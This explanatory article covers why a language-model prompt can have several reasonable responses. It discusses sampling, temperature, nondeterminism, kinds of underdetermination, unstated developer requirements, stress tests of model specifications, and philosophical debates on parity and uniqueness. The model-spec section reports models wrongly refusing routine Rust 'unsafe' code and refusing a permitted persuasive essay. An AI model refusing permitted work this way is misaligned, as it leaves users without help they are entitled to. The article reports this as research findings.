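# Output multiplicity and underdetermination in language model responses

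## What it means for a prompt to have several reasonable responses

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. A prompt is the request a user sends it, such as a question, a task, or a document with an instruction. The context is anything else the model receives with the prompt, such as earlier turns of the conversation or standing instructions from the company running the service.

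Some prompts have one right answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", where the answer is Canberra. Others have several reasonable responses. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) gives the example "Write about a famous physicist." A page on Albert Einstein, Marie Curie or Richard Feynman would do. The user didn't say which physicist, so a page on Curie is no less correct than one on Einstein.

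A response is *reasonable* if a competent judge would accept it, given only the prompt and its context. *Underdetermination* means that a prompt and its context allow several reasonable responses that differ in meaning. *Output multiplicity* means that one prompt can yield several such responses, either from one model on different occasions or from different models.

A user normally sees only one of the reasonable responses to a prompt. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that models often commit to one reading of a request without mentioning the others. Knowing how a model produces text helps explain why it gives a particular response and why it might give a different one to the same prompt later.

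### From a prompt to a response

A model doesn't produce a response in one go. It produces tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, one after another. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, based on all the text so far. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

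$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is a setting, the temperature. Leave it at 1 for the moment.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system handles a refund request with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13, so looking up the order has a probability of 12.18/19.13, or about 64%.

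The software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. One way to do this is to lay the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number in that range, and take the token whose stretch of the line contains it. In the refund case, a draw of 0.50 would give a lookup, and a draw of 0.70 would give an escalation. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure, with the model computing new scores from the extended text. A different draw early on can therefore change everything that follows.

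The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{n=1}^{L}P(o_n\mid x,\,o_1,\dots,o_{n-1})$$

Here $o_n$ is the $n$th token and $L$ is the length of the response. These probabilities, over every possible response to a prompt, are the model's *output distribution* for that prompt. The distribution is too large to write out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens. But anyone can send the same prompt many times and look at the responses.

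Temperature changes how evenly the probability is spread. For the refund example, with the same four scores throughout, the figures are:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one makes less likely tokens more probable. The ranking at a given step never changes, so looking up the order comes first at every temperature. Setting $T$ to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers "temperature zero" normally skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

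### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one response

In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always give the same response to the same prompt, though in theory it should. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) observes that a lot of model testing assumes it does.

The cause is that computers round numbers as they go, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order varies because a company serving a model to the public processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which changes with traffic, affects how the chip splits up its sums. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the primary reason for the variation. A forum summary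 of the post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt in the lab's test produced 80 different completions, but only one after the lab substituted routines whose results don't depend on the batch. Software for serving models has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

An error in the last digits can change the chosen token only where two candidates are nearly tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities themselves rather than the finished text, using four models small enough to run on a single chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. So the rounding matters mostly at points where the model already had more than one live option. (Those options may just be two ways of phrasing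 the same thing.)

Some newer models also no longer let developers turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return an error if the temperature isn't the default.

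Even if engineers removed this variation, so that a model always gave the same response to the same prompt, a prompt could still have several reasonable responses. For example, a model might always name Einstein when asked for a famous physicist, but Feynman would also be a good answer.

### What belongs to the task and what belongs to the model

The set of reasonable responses depends on the prompt, the context and the standards of whoever is competent to judge. It does not depend on any language model, unlike the output distribution, which is how likely a particular model is to give each response under particular settings.

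*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) formally defines underdetermination as a property of the prompt. Let $F_x$ be the facts and premises available in prompt $x$, and $S_x$ the set of answers compatible with them. The prompt determines its answer if $S_x$ has one member and is underdetermined if $S_x$ has more than one. One of Venugopal's examples is the choice of which of two students should receive a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. A rule that rewards merit selects A, a rule that rewards need selects B, and the prompt doesn't specify which rule applies.

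Taken literally, this definition allows too many responses. The answer "Lyon" is compatible with the words "What is the capital of France?" Venugopal narrows the answers to Paris by adding outside factual knowledge to the premises. The competent judge in the definition of a reasonable response serves the same purpose. The judge knows geography, but knows nothing about the user beyond what is in the prompt and context.

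The range of reasonable responses to a prompt and the range of responses a model gives can each change without the other. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used 31 very short prompts, such as "Name a color" and "Name an animal", each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1, and varied only the format of the reply. Asking for a structured format made the answers less diverse, even though the format doesn't change how many animals would be reasonable answers.

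There is some evidence that a model's distribution partly mirrors the set of reasonable responses, so that its answers vary more when more responses are reasonable. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, built a tool for writing branching stories with GPT-3, an early large model. They noticed that the model often put more than 99% of the probability on one token when there was essentially one correct continuation. When it spread the probability around, branching was more likely to produce a rich range of coherent continuations.

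The variation in a model's answers doesn't reliably show whether a prompt has several reasonable responses, however. A model that doesn't know the capital of a country may spread its probability over several cities, though only one is right. A model can also settle on one answer when several are reasonable. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks whose descriptions left out needed details. On average, the models' programs differed more than they had for the complete descriptions, by a factor of 2.79. Yet on one set of basic Python tasks, for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete descriptions (depending on the model and the version of the tasks), all ten generated programs behaved indistinguishably, so the output alone would not have shown that details were missing.

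Crossing the two gives four cases:

| | The model gives one response | The model gives several responses |
|---|---|---|
| **One reasonable response** | Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra" every time. | Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra" on one run, "Sydney" on the next and "Melbourne" after that. |
| **Several reasonable responses** | Asked to write about a famous physicist, it writes about Einstein every time. | Asked to write about a famous physicist, it writes about Einstein, Curie, Feynman and many others. |

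In the top right, the variation is a fault because at most one of the answers can be right. In the bottom right, it is harmless and may well be useful. The bottom left is easy to miss because each individual response is fine. The table shows only how many different responses a model gives, not whether they are correct, so a model that answered "Sydney" every time would be in the top left alongside one that is always correct.

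Real models fall between the two lower cells. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked models to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, and they named Einstein most often.

A single response can't show which case applies. People who write prompts for a living seem to know this. In the interviews behind *Beyond One Output* (2026), one participant described having their husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to bring out the rarer behaviours. Repeated runs can identify the column of the table, but identifying the row takes somebody who knows what the acceptable answers are.

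### Wording, meaning and action

So far "different responses" has meant responses that differ in meaning. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings of tokens and the same answer. If such pairs counted as two responses, practically every prompt would be underdetermined and the word would be useless. Differences in meaning among a model's responses to one prompt are *response variation*, a term that applies whether or not the responses are reasonable. (Measures such as semantic entropy deal with paraphrase by grouping responses with the same meaning before computing how spread out they are.)

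Whether two responses count as the same answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. An essay on Einstein's theory of relativity and an essay on his politics are the same answer if the question is which physicist the model picks, but different answers if the question is what a reader learns.

Responses can differ in meaning without changing what the user would do. One response might recommend scholarship student A for the higher grades, and another might recommend A as the likelier of the two to finish the degree, but A gets the money either way. A response that recommends B would change who gets it. The amount of differing text is a poor guide to whether the user's action would change. Hydari and Iqbal compare two database queries, one selecting customers whose status is "active" and the other selecting those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries look nearly identical, but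 a refund run based on the second would also reach the pending customers. Two long essays on different physicists might not lead the user to act differently. Sometimes one action is acceptable under every reading, preference or objective the prompt leaves open, and the user can take it without settling which of them applies.

The scholarship case raises most of the questions that matter here. What did the prompt leave out, and are there other ways a prompt can leave its response open? Are A and B both right, or is only one right but hard to establish? If a model answers A in seven runs out of ten, how should that be measured, and does it show that the model is uncertain or that the question has two answers? If a model always answers A, it gives only part of the range of reasonable responses, but how large a part? Doctors, lawyers and data analysts ask models questions where different reasonable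 responses lead to different decisions, so it matters how often this happens and how a system should choose a response when it does.

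## Why a prompt can leave the response open

The scholarship prompt has two reasonable responses because it doesn't specify whether merit or need should count for more. "Name a desert animal" has dozens, but nobody has to choose a rule before answering it. It's worth knowing why a prompt is open, because the reason determines what, if anything, would narrow the responses down. Five reasons cover most cases:

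| Why the response is open | Example | How to recognise it | What would narrow the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many correct answers | "Name a desert animal." | Someone who knew all the facts, including everything about the user, would still accept several answers. | Nothing, and nothing needs to |
| Missing information | "Recommend me a good book." | A true statement about the user or their situation would rule out answers that are reasonable now. | A fact from the user |
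| Ambiguous wording | "Who is the man with the telescope in 'I saw the man with the telescope'?" | The same words can be true on one reading and false on another, with no change in the facts. | A choice of reading |
| Unsettled standards or values | "Which student should get the scholarship?" | People who agree on the facts and the wording still disagree, because they give different things priority. | A choice of standard |
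| Unsettled evidence | "How did Alexander the Great die?" | Only one answer can be right, but well-informed people defend several. | New evidence |

### Telling the five apart

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) contrast "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", which has one correct answer, with "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has many. They call the second prompt "underspecified", but explain in a footnote that they use the word only as a label. The request itself seems complete, since the user asked for one country and any Spanish-speaking country will do. Adding a condition, such as that the country be in South America, would make it a different question.

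"Recommend me a good book" looks similar, because there are many good books. But as Kirsten and colleagues note, the answer depends on the user's age, interests and language, and the prompt gives none of them. If the user turns out to be seven years old, *Middlemarch* is no longer a reasonable suggestion. (Plenty of other books still are, so a fact from the user can turn a case of missing information into one of many correct answers.)

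Linguists use "ambiguous" more narrowly than everyday speakers, who apply it to almost any unclear request. *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models* (Wildenburg, 2023) compares two sentences. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two readings, because the speaker may have looked through the telescope or the man may have had it. "We will meet there" has only one reading, although a listener needs to know who "we" are and where "there" is.

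The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes a test for whether a word is ambiguous or merely unspecific, which is to affirm and deny the word in one sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true if the speaker is standing by a river, so "bank" is ambiguous. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, so "aunt" is merely unspecific about whether she is on the mother's or the father's side. The test works less well where one meaning includes the other, as with "dog", which can mean any canine or only a male one.

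In *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), Zwicky and Sadock warned against calling a sentence ambiguous just because an extra word would settle what it leaves open. In an ambiguous sentence, the extra word would select one of the meanings already there. Adding "white" to "She wore a sweater" settles the colour by supplying new content, since "sweater" never had a separate meaning for each colour.

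Research on language models often ignores this distinction. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) uses "prompt ambiguity" for a question about a car's cargo space that doesn't specify whether the rear seats are up or down. By the linguists' test, this question is missing information rather than ambiguous. The paper suggests giving every plausible answer or asking the user, and the label makes little difference to that remedy.

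Informed people can disagree because the evidence is unsettled or because the standard is. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the question would remain open if all the facts were known. Ancient writers describe Alexander falling ill with a fever, and historians have proposed malaria, typhoid and poison, among other causes. Nobody has found his tomb, but if someone did and tests on the body identified the cause, the argument would end. A scholarship committee, however, could know everything about both students and still have to decide whether to reward merit or need.

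A question that the available evidence can't settle, such as how Alexander died, is also different from one that a model can't answer because its training data lacks the information. Prabhudesai and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2023 that is asked about a 2024 car. The manufacturer has the answer, so the model only has to look it up.

### How common open prompts are

Kirsten and colleagues sort prompts differently, by whether the prompt is sufficiently specified and by whether the set of valid answers is finite or infinite. Their examples are:

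| | Underspecified | Correctly specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Infinite answer set** | "Why do people lie?" | "Write a poem about AI." |
| **Finite answer set** | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." |

The size of the set matters for measurement. A researcher can list a finite set and check a model's answers against it, but has to group the members of an infinite one into types, such as the themes of poems. (Jain and colleagues go further and divide prompts into eight kinds of task, according to which differences a user would notice. For a maths problem it might be the method of solution, and for a story the plot.)

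The typology is less useful for deciding how to handle an open prompt, because "underspecified" covers missing information, ambiguous wording and unsettled standards. Kirsten and colleagues also count "Write a short story about a well-known chemist" as underspecified, though any well-known chemist would satisfy the request. The question about Alexander does not clearly fit anywhere in the table, because it is precise and its difficulty does not depend on the number of valid answers.

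They then applied the typology to WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. From the English, non-toxic questions put to GPT-4 models, they kept those that were 15 to 100 characters long and ended in a question mark, drew 500 at random, and had GPT-4o label them. It labelled 288 as having several valid answers and 89 as having infinitely many, about 75% in total. It also labelled more than 75% as underspecified, so at least half of the questions must have been labelled both as underspecified and as having more than one valid answer.

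These figures are rough. The labelling instructions defined a question with multiple valid answers as one to which different people could give different answers, which also covers questions with one right answer that some people get wrong. The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand in their other experiments, but not in this one. The filters also removed long prompts, which tend to include more context, and instructions like "Write a poem", which tend to be open. Still, open questions would be rare only if GPT-4o had mislabelled a great many questions.

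### Requirements that developers leave out

Someone chatting with a model can fix an omission in the next message, but a developer writing an application's standing instructions can't, because the same instructions have to work for every user. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to requirements that a developer cares about but doesn't write down. For example, if a travel assistant's instructions don't mention visas, an itinerary follows them whether or not it includes a visa reminder.

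The researchers assembled 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code. Some came from prompts already in use. GPT-4o generated the rest, by brainstorming or by looking for faults in other models' output, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each test prompt included ten of the 20 requirements for its task, in rotation, so that each requirement appeared equally often. Automatic checkers tested each response against the requirements, including those the prompt left out. In a sample of 1,095 verdicts, a human reviewer agreed with the checkers 95.6% of the time on average.

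Yang and colleagues found that leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, which the researchers call guessing it. The models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply in particular situations, such as warning about the weather when it could affect a trip.

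The 41.1% figure depends heavily on which requirements were on the list. One was that product descriptions be in English, which a model is unlikely to miss. On two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of the requirements.

A model that meets an unstated requirement today may not do so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Across updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A developer who relied on skimmable text would have seen the application's output change without changing the prompt.

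Developers might hope to catch such problems by reading sample outputs, but that can take a lot of reading. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a fraction $p_r$ of inputs, the model violates it in a fraction $p_v$ of those, and the developer notices a fraction $p_n$ of the violations. The chance of discovering the problem from any one output is $p_r p_v p_n$, so to discover it with probability $p_s$ the developer must read

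$$N=\frac{\log(1-p_s)}{\log(1-p_r\,p_v\,p_n)}$$

outputs, if they are independent. For a requirement that is relevant to 20% of inputs, that the model violates half the time and that the developer never overlooks, the chance per output is 0.1. A 95% chance of discovery then takes 29 outputs, and the developer would have to repeat the exercise for every new version of the model.

Writing every requirement into a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted. For 11.4% of pairs, including one lowered the success rate on the other by more than 5%. For instance, making a code explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with describing how the code handles errors. In other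 cases there was no obvious conflict, and the model seems to have overlooked a requirement. For example, GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well handle 19 instructions better. But following instructions better doesn't help when two of them really conflict. Leaving some out on purpose can work better than stating them all. Yang and colleagues built a program that searches for the requirements worth stating, and it raised average performance by 3.8% while shortening prompts by 41–45%.

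### When written standards don't settle the case

When two requirements conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority. AI companies face this problem on a much larger scale when they write model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests where these documents don't settle how the model should respond.

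They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. After generating variants and filtering them, they had over 300,000 requests. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them, and Claude Opus 4 helped score each response from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ is

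$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{SD}(r_1^v,\dots,r_{12}^v)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. In other words, it is the spread of the scores on whichever value divides the models more. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

That could mean that different companies want different things. So Zhang and colleagues checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which was then the only detailed one available to the public. Three models from different companies judged the responses by majority vote. In a random sample of requests, they found that all five responses violated the specification 1.1% of the time. For requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. When five quite different responses all fail, the most likely explanation is that the rules are unclear or contradictory.

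One such request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One response emphasised social equity and another the market. Zhang and colleagues consider both defensible, yet both violated the specification's instruction to assume an objective point of view. It's hard to see what an objective answer would have been.

The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response acceptable because nothing in it was false. Claude Sonnet 4 objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Overall, pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

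A more detailed specification could settle many of these cases by choosing a standard. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or are too vague, the annotators who rank a model's responses for training have to use their own discretion.

Disagreement between models isn't a reliable sign of an unsettled standard. Some models in the stress test mistakenly refused a request for code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a routine part of the language. Agreement doesn't prove that a standard is settled, either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this refusal conflicts with the specification's rule about presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

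### One prompt, several sources

A prompt can leave the response open for more than one reason. Prabhudesai and colleagues imagine a user who asks how long it takes to get from New York to London by train. The user may mean London, Ontario, or may have typed "train" instead of "plane". Even if the user clearly meant "plane", the model may not have learned how long the flight takes, and the flight time varies with the wind.

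"Which continent is the most diverse?" is harder to classify. Kirsten and colleagues treat it as open because the prompt doesn't define "diverse". The word probably isn't ambiguous by the test that separates "bank" from "aunt", since it means "varied" throughout. But the prompt doesn't say in what respect the continent should be varied. The user can specify that, and the answer depends on it. Africa has the greatest human genetic diversity, for example, while South America has the most bird species.

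Suppose the user is interested in languages. There is still a standard to choose. Imagine that continent X has ten languages, one spoken by 91% of the population and the others by 1% each, while continent Y has four, each spoken by a quarter. X has more languages. But another common measure of diversity is the chance that two people picked at random speak different ones. If $p_i$ is the share of people who speak language $i$, that chance is

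$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

which comes to about 0.17 for X and 0.75 for Y. Counting languages makes X more diverse, and the other measure makes Y more diverse. No survey could establish which measure is the right one.

Once the user has picked a measure, the answer depends on counts of languages and their speakers. Better surveys would improve these counts, except where they depend on whether two ways of speaking are separate languages or dialects of one. That is partly a matter of convention, so it requires another choice of standard. Once the standards and counts are settled, only one continent can be the *most* diverse, barring a tie. If the user had asked for *a* diverse continent, there could still be several correct answers.

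The order in which people settle these things matters too. There's no point in surveying languages if the user wanted to know about birds.

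## Whether more than one response is really right

Someone could agree that prompts leave things out and still doubt that two different responses to one prompt are ever equally right. Perhaps one is always best, and anyone who accepts the others hasn't thought hard enough. The argument would go:

1. A good enough judge can weigh every consideration that bears on a response.
2. Weighing them ranks all the possible responses.
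3. Exact ties are rare.
4. So one response is nearly always best.

Even if this is right, several responses can still be reasonable, because a competent judge can accept a response without thinking it the best. A teacher can give two essays full marks and still prefer one. But a better judge would almost always have a reason to pick a particular response from among the reasonable ones.

The claim that responses don't tie is the easiest to test. It's plausible for essays, which can be better or worse in countless small ways, but false for "Name a desert animal", because "camel" and "scorpion" both do everything the user asked. Someone could break the tie by preferring the more familiar animal, but the user didn't ask for a familiar one. Ties are common when a request sets a requirement that a response either meets or doesn't.

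The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that people can often rank things that have no common unit. A lifetime achievement adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, though no unit measures both. The lack of a unit makes weighing look harder in the scholarship case, where nobody can say how many grade points are worth as much as severe financial need. A comparison does need a covering consideration, Chang's term for the respect in which things are compared. Suppose that for the scholarship it is how deserving each student is, with merit and need both counting.

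### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The scholarship committee may think that neither student is more deserving even though the two aren't tied. Suppose student A's grade average rises from 9.5 to 9.6 and nothing else changes. A is now slightly more deserving than before, so if the two had been tied, A should now win. But the committee may still think that neither is more deserving.

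This is the small-improvement argument, with A+ standing for the improved version of A. The premises are that A is neither better nor worse than B, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B as well as A, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. *Hard Choices* cites experimental work suggesting that people do make judgments of this kind.

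If the argument works, weighing doesn't always produce a ranking. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such options can still be comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Chang starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, then improves the sculptor in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. No step that small, Chang argues, could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

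This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so a single grain would count as a heap. Chang anticipates the worry, but Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's defence fails because "comparable with" is itself vague. If Elson is right, Mozart and Michelangelo might simply be incomparable. That would be a problem for parity, but it wouldn't support the view that there is a single best response, because incomparable options have no ranking either.

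A better defense of the ranking is that one student really is more deserving and the committee can't tell which. An extra 0.1 is then too small to make the difference detectable. Chang replies with choices where the chooser can hardly be mistaken. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but still not tastier than the sorbet. If that much cream might fall within the person's margin of error, the example can use more.

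But people have an authority about their own tastes that a committee doesn't have about who is more deserving.

*Hard Choices* answers that practical certainty is enough, and that a chooser can sometimes be practically certain that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. But the dispute is about whether the committee is entitled to that certainty.

Others explain such cases by vagueness. Chang attributes to the philosopher John Broome the view that it can be neither true nor false that one option is better, because "better" has borderline cases. Each precise meaning of "deserving" might rank the students, but nothing would favour one meaning over another. Chang objects that a coin toss would then settle the matter, which doesn't fit how hard such choices are. That objection may hold for choosing a career, but choosing which famous physicist to write about isn't hard. If vagueness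 is the explanation, even a fully informed judge couldn't fault the choice of either student.

So the ranking holds only if there is a hidden fact about which option is better. Even then, a committee that cannot discover that fact would have little use for it.

### What the evidence supports

The small-improvement argument is about value. The corresponding dispute about factual questions is whether a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude towards each claim. Philosophers call the view that it does *uniqueness* and call its opponents permissivists.

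Roger White defends uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He describes a juror who thinks the evidence makes it equally rational to believe the defendant guilty or innocent. Instead of weighing the evidence, the juror could take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, and the evidence would permit whichever belief resulted. But taking a random pill is obviously no way to find out whether someone committed a crime, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

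Permissivists reply that two people can weigh the same evidence differently because each has a different but rational set of standards, as described in Wilson (2017). The pill is then a bad idea by the juror's own standards, since half the time it would produce a belief that is probably false by those standards. White's side can ask why the juror should trust those standards if other, equally rational standards lead to the opposite verdict.

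A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a new drug has helped seven of ten patients, and two doctors estimate the chance that it will help the next one. A common statistical method represents a doctor's starting assumption as $a$ imaginary earlier successes and $b$ imaginary failures, which gives

$$\frac{7+a}{10+a+b}$$

A doctor who starts with one success and one failure gets 8/12, or about 0.67, and thinks the drug will probably help. A more sceptical doctor, who starts with one success and nine failures, gets 8/20, or 0.40, and thinks it probably won't.

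A defender of uniqueness would ask where the nine failures came from. If the sceptical doctor knows that most new drugs fail, the two doctors have different evidence. If not, the assumption seems unsupported. But everyone has to start with some values of $a$ and $b$, and the data from the ten patients can't determine them. The dispute therefore depends on whether rationality alone determines a single starting point.

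*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises a different objection, that permissivists can't explain why some cases are permissive or how permissive they are. The drug example suggests part of an answer, which is that more evidence leaves less room for disagreement. If the drug had helped 700 of 1,000 patients, the doctors' estimates would be about 0.70 and 0.69. But this doesn't explain which starting assumptions are rational.

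Even if uniqueness is true, the evidence need not identify a single cause of Alexander the Great's death. The one attitude it supports might be to suspend judgment, or to think malaria somewhat more likely than poison. A response that flatly asserted malaria or typhoid would then be overconfident. The best response would report how strong the evidence is for each cause.

### The right answer in law

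Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a legal question can have more than one right answer, but judges still have to decide cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought judges have discretion in such cases. A University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog quotes his remark that where a rule-making authority must exercise discretion, there isn't "one uniquely correct answer to be found", but rather a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

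Ronald Dworkin replied that law contains principles as well as rules. In an 1889 New York case, a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The rules about wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that a judge who runs out of rules still has law to apply. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, describes how Dworkin's ideal judge would decide a hard case. The judge would find the theory that shows the existing law in its best moral light and give whatever answer follows from it.

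Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer*, argued against two arguments for Hart's side. One is that there is a gap between "valid" and "not valid", so that neither may be the right answer about a contract, for example. Dworkin replied that concepts like validity are tied to what judges must do. A judge has a duty to enforce the contract if it is valid and no such duty if it isn't, which leaves no room for a third verdict.

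The other argument is that legal language is vague. Dworkin imagined a statute that voids "sacrilegious" contracts, and a contract signed on a Sunday. People disagree about whether that is sacrilegious. But if the legal system has a principle that courts should read vague statutes narrowly, the contract is valid even though the word is still vague. Dworkin accepted that the arguments on both sides could be exactly balanced, but thought this would be extremely rare in a developed legal system.

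This repeats the claim about ties, and the same objection applies, because two legal arguments may be neither tied nor ranked. In a postscript published after his death, Hart conceded that he had said too little about principles, but maintained that they too leave some cases open. Principles can conflict, and two conscientious judges may disagree about which theory shows the law in its best light. The fact that a court has to give one verdict doesn't mean that the law determines which one.

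Dworkin's best response is that people can disagree even when a question has a right answer, as they do in history and science. Judges can also have discretion and still be bound by legal standards. Dworkin read Hart as giving judges "strong" discretion, in which no legal standards bind them. Shiner argues that this reading can't be established, although Hart's language and metaphors invite it. On a more modest reading, the law rules out many verdicts but still leaves more than one.

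### Best given the facts, reasonable given the prompt

Specifying what the judge is supposed to know resolves part of the dispute. If a user asks for a good book, many recommendations are reasonable given only the prompt, but one might be the best for a judge who knows everything about the user.

In symbols, let $W_x$ be the set of situations compatible with prompt $x$, and let $r^*(s)$ be the best response in situation $s$. Even if every situation has exactly one best response, the set

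$$\{r^*(s): s\in W_x\}$$

can have many members, because very different users could have sent the same request.

A defender of the single best response can retreat to probabilities. If 55% of the people who send the prompt would prefer a thriller and 45% a history, and everyone cares equally about getting what they prefer, the thriller is the better bet. But the 55% comes from knowledge of a particular service's users, and it would change with the service. Nor does a slightly better bet make the history book an unreasonable suggestion. (Which one a system should choose is a separate question.)

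The distinction works for missing information and most ambiguous wording, but not for unsettled standards, as in the scholarship case. Disagreement among physicians can come from missing information, if a patient's notes omit something, or from unsettled standards, if the physicians weigh the same risks differently.

### Separating mistakes from valid disagreement

Researchers who build test sets need a practical way to decide whether a disagreement is legitimate. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised one in *VariErr NLI* that relies on the reasons people give for their answers. Their task was natural language inference, in which a person reads two statements and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

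The researchers took 500 pairs of statements from a collection already known for disagreement. In the first round, four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that this design has the advantage of capturing the annotators' reasoning when they chose the labels, rather than a justification they came up with later.

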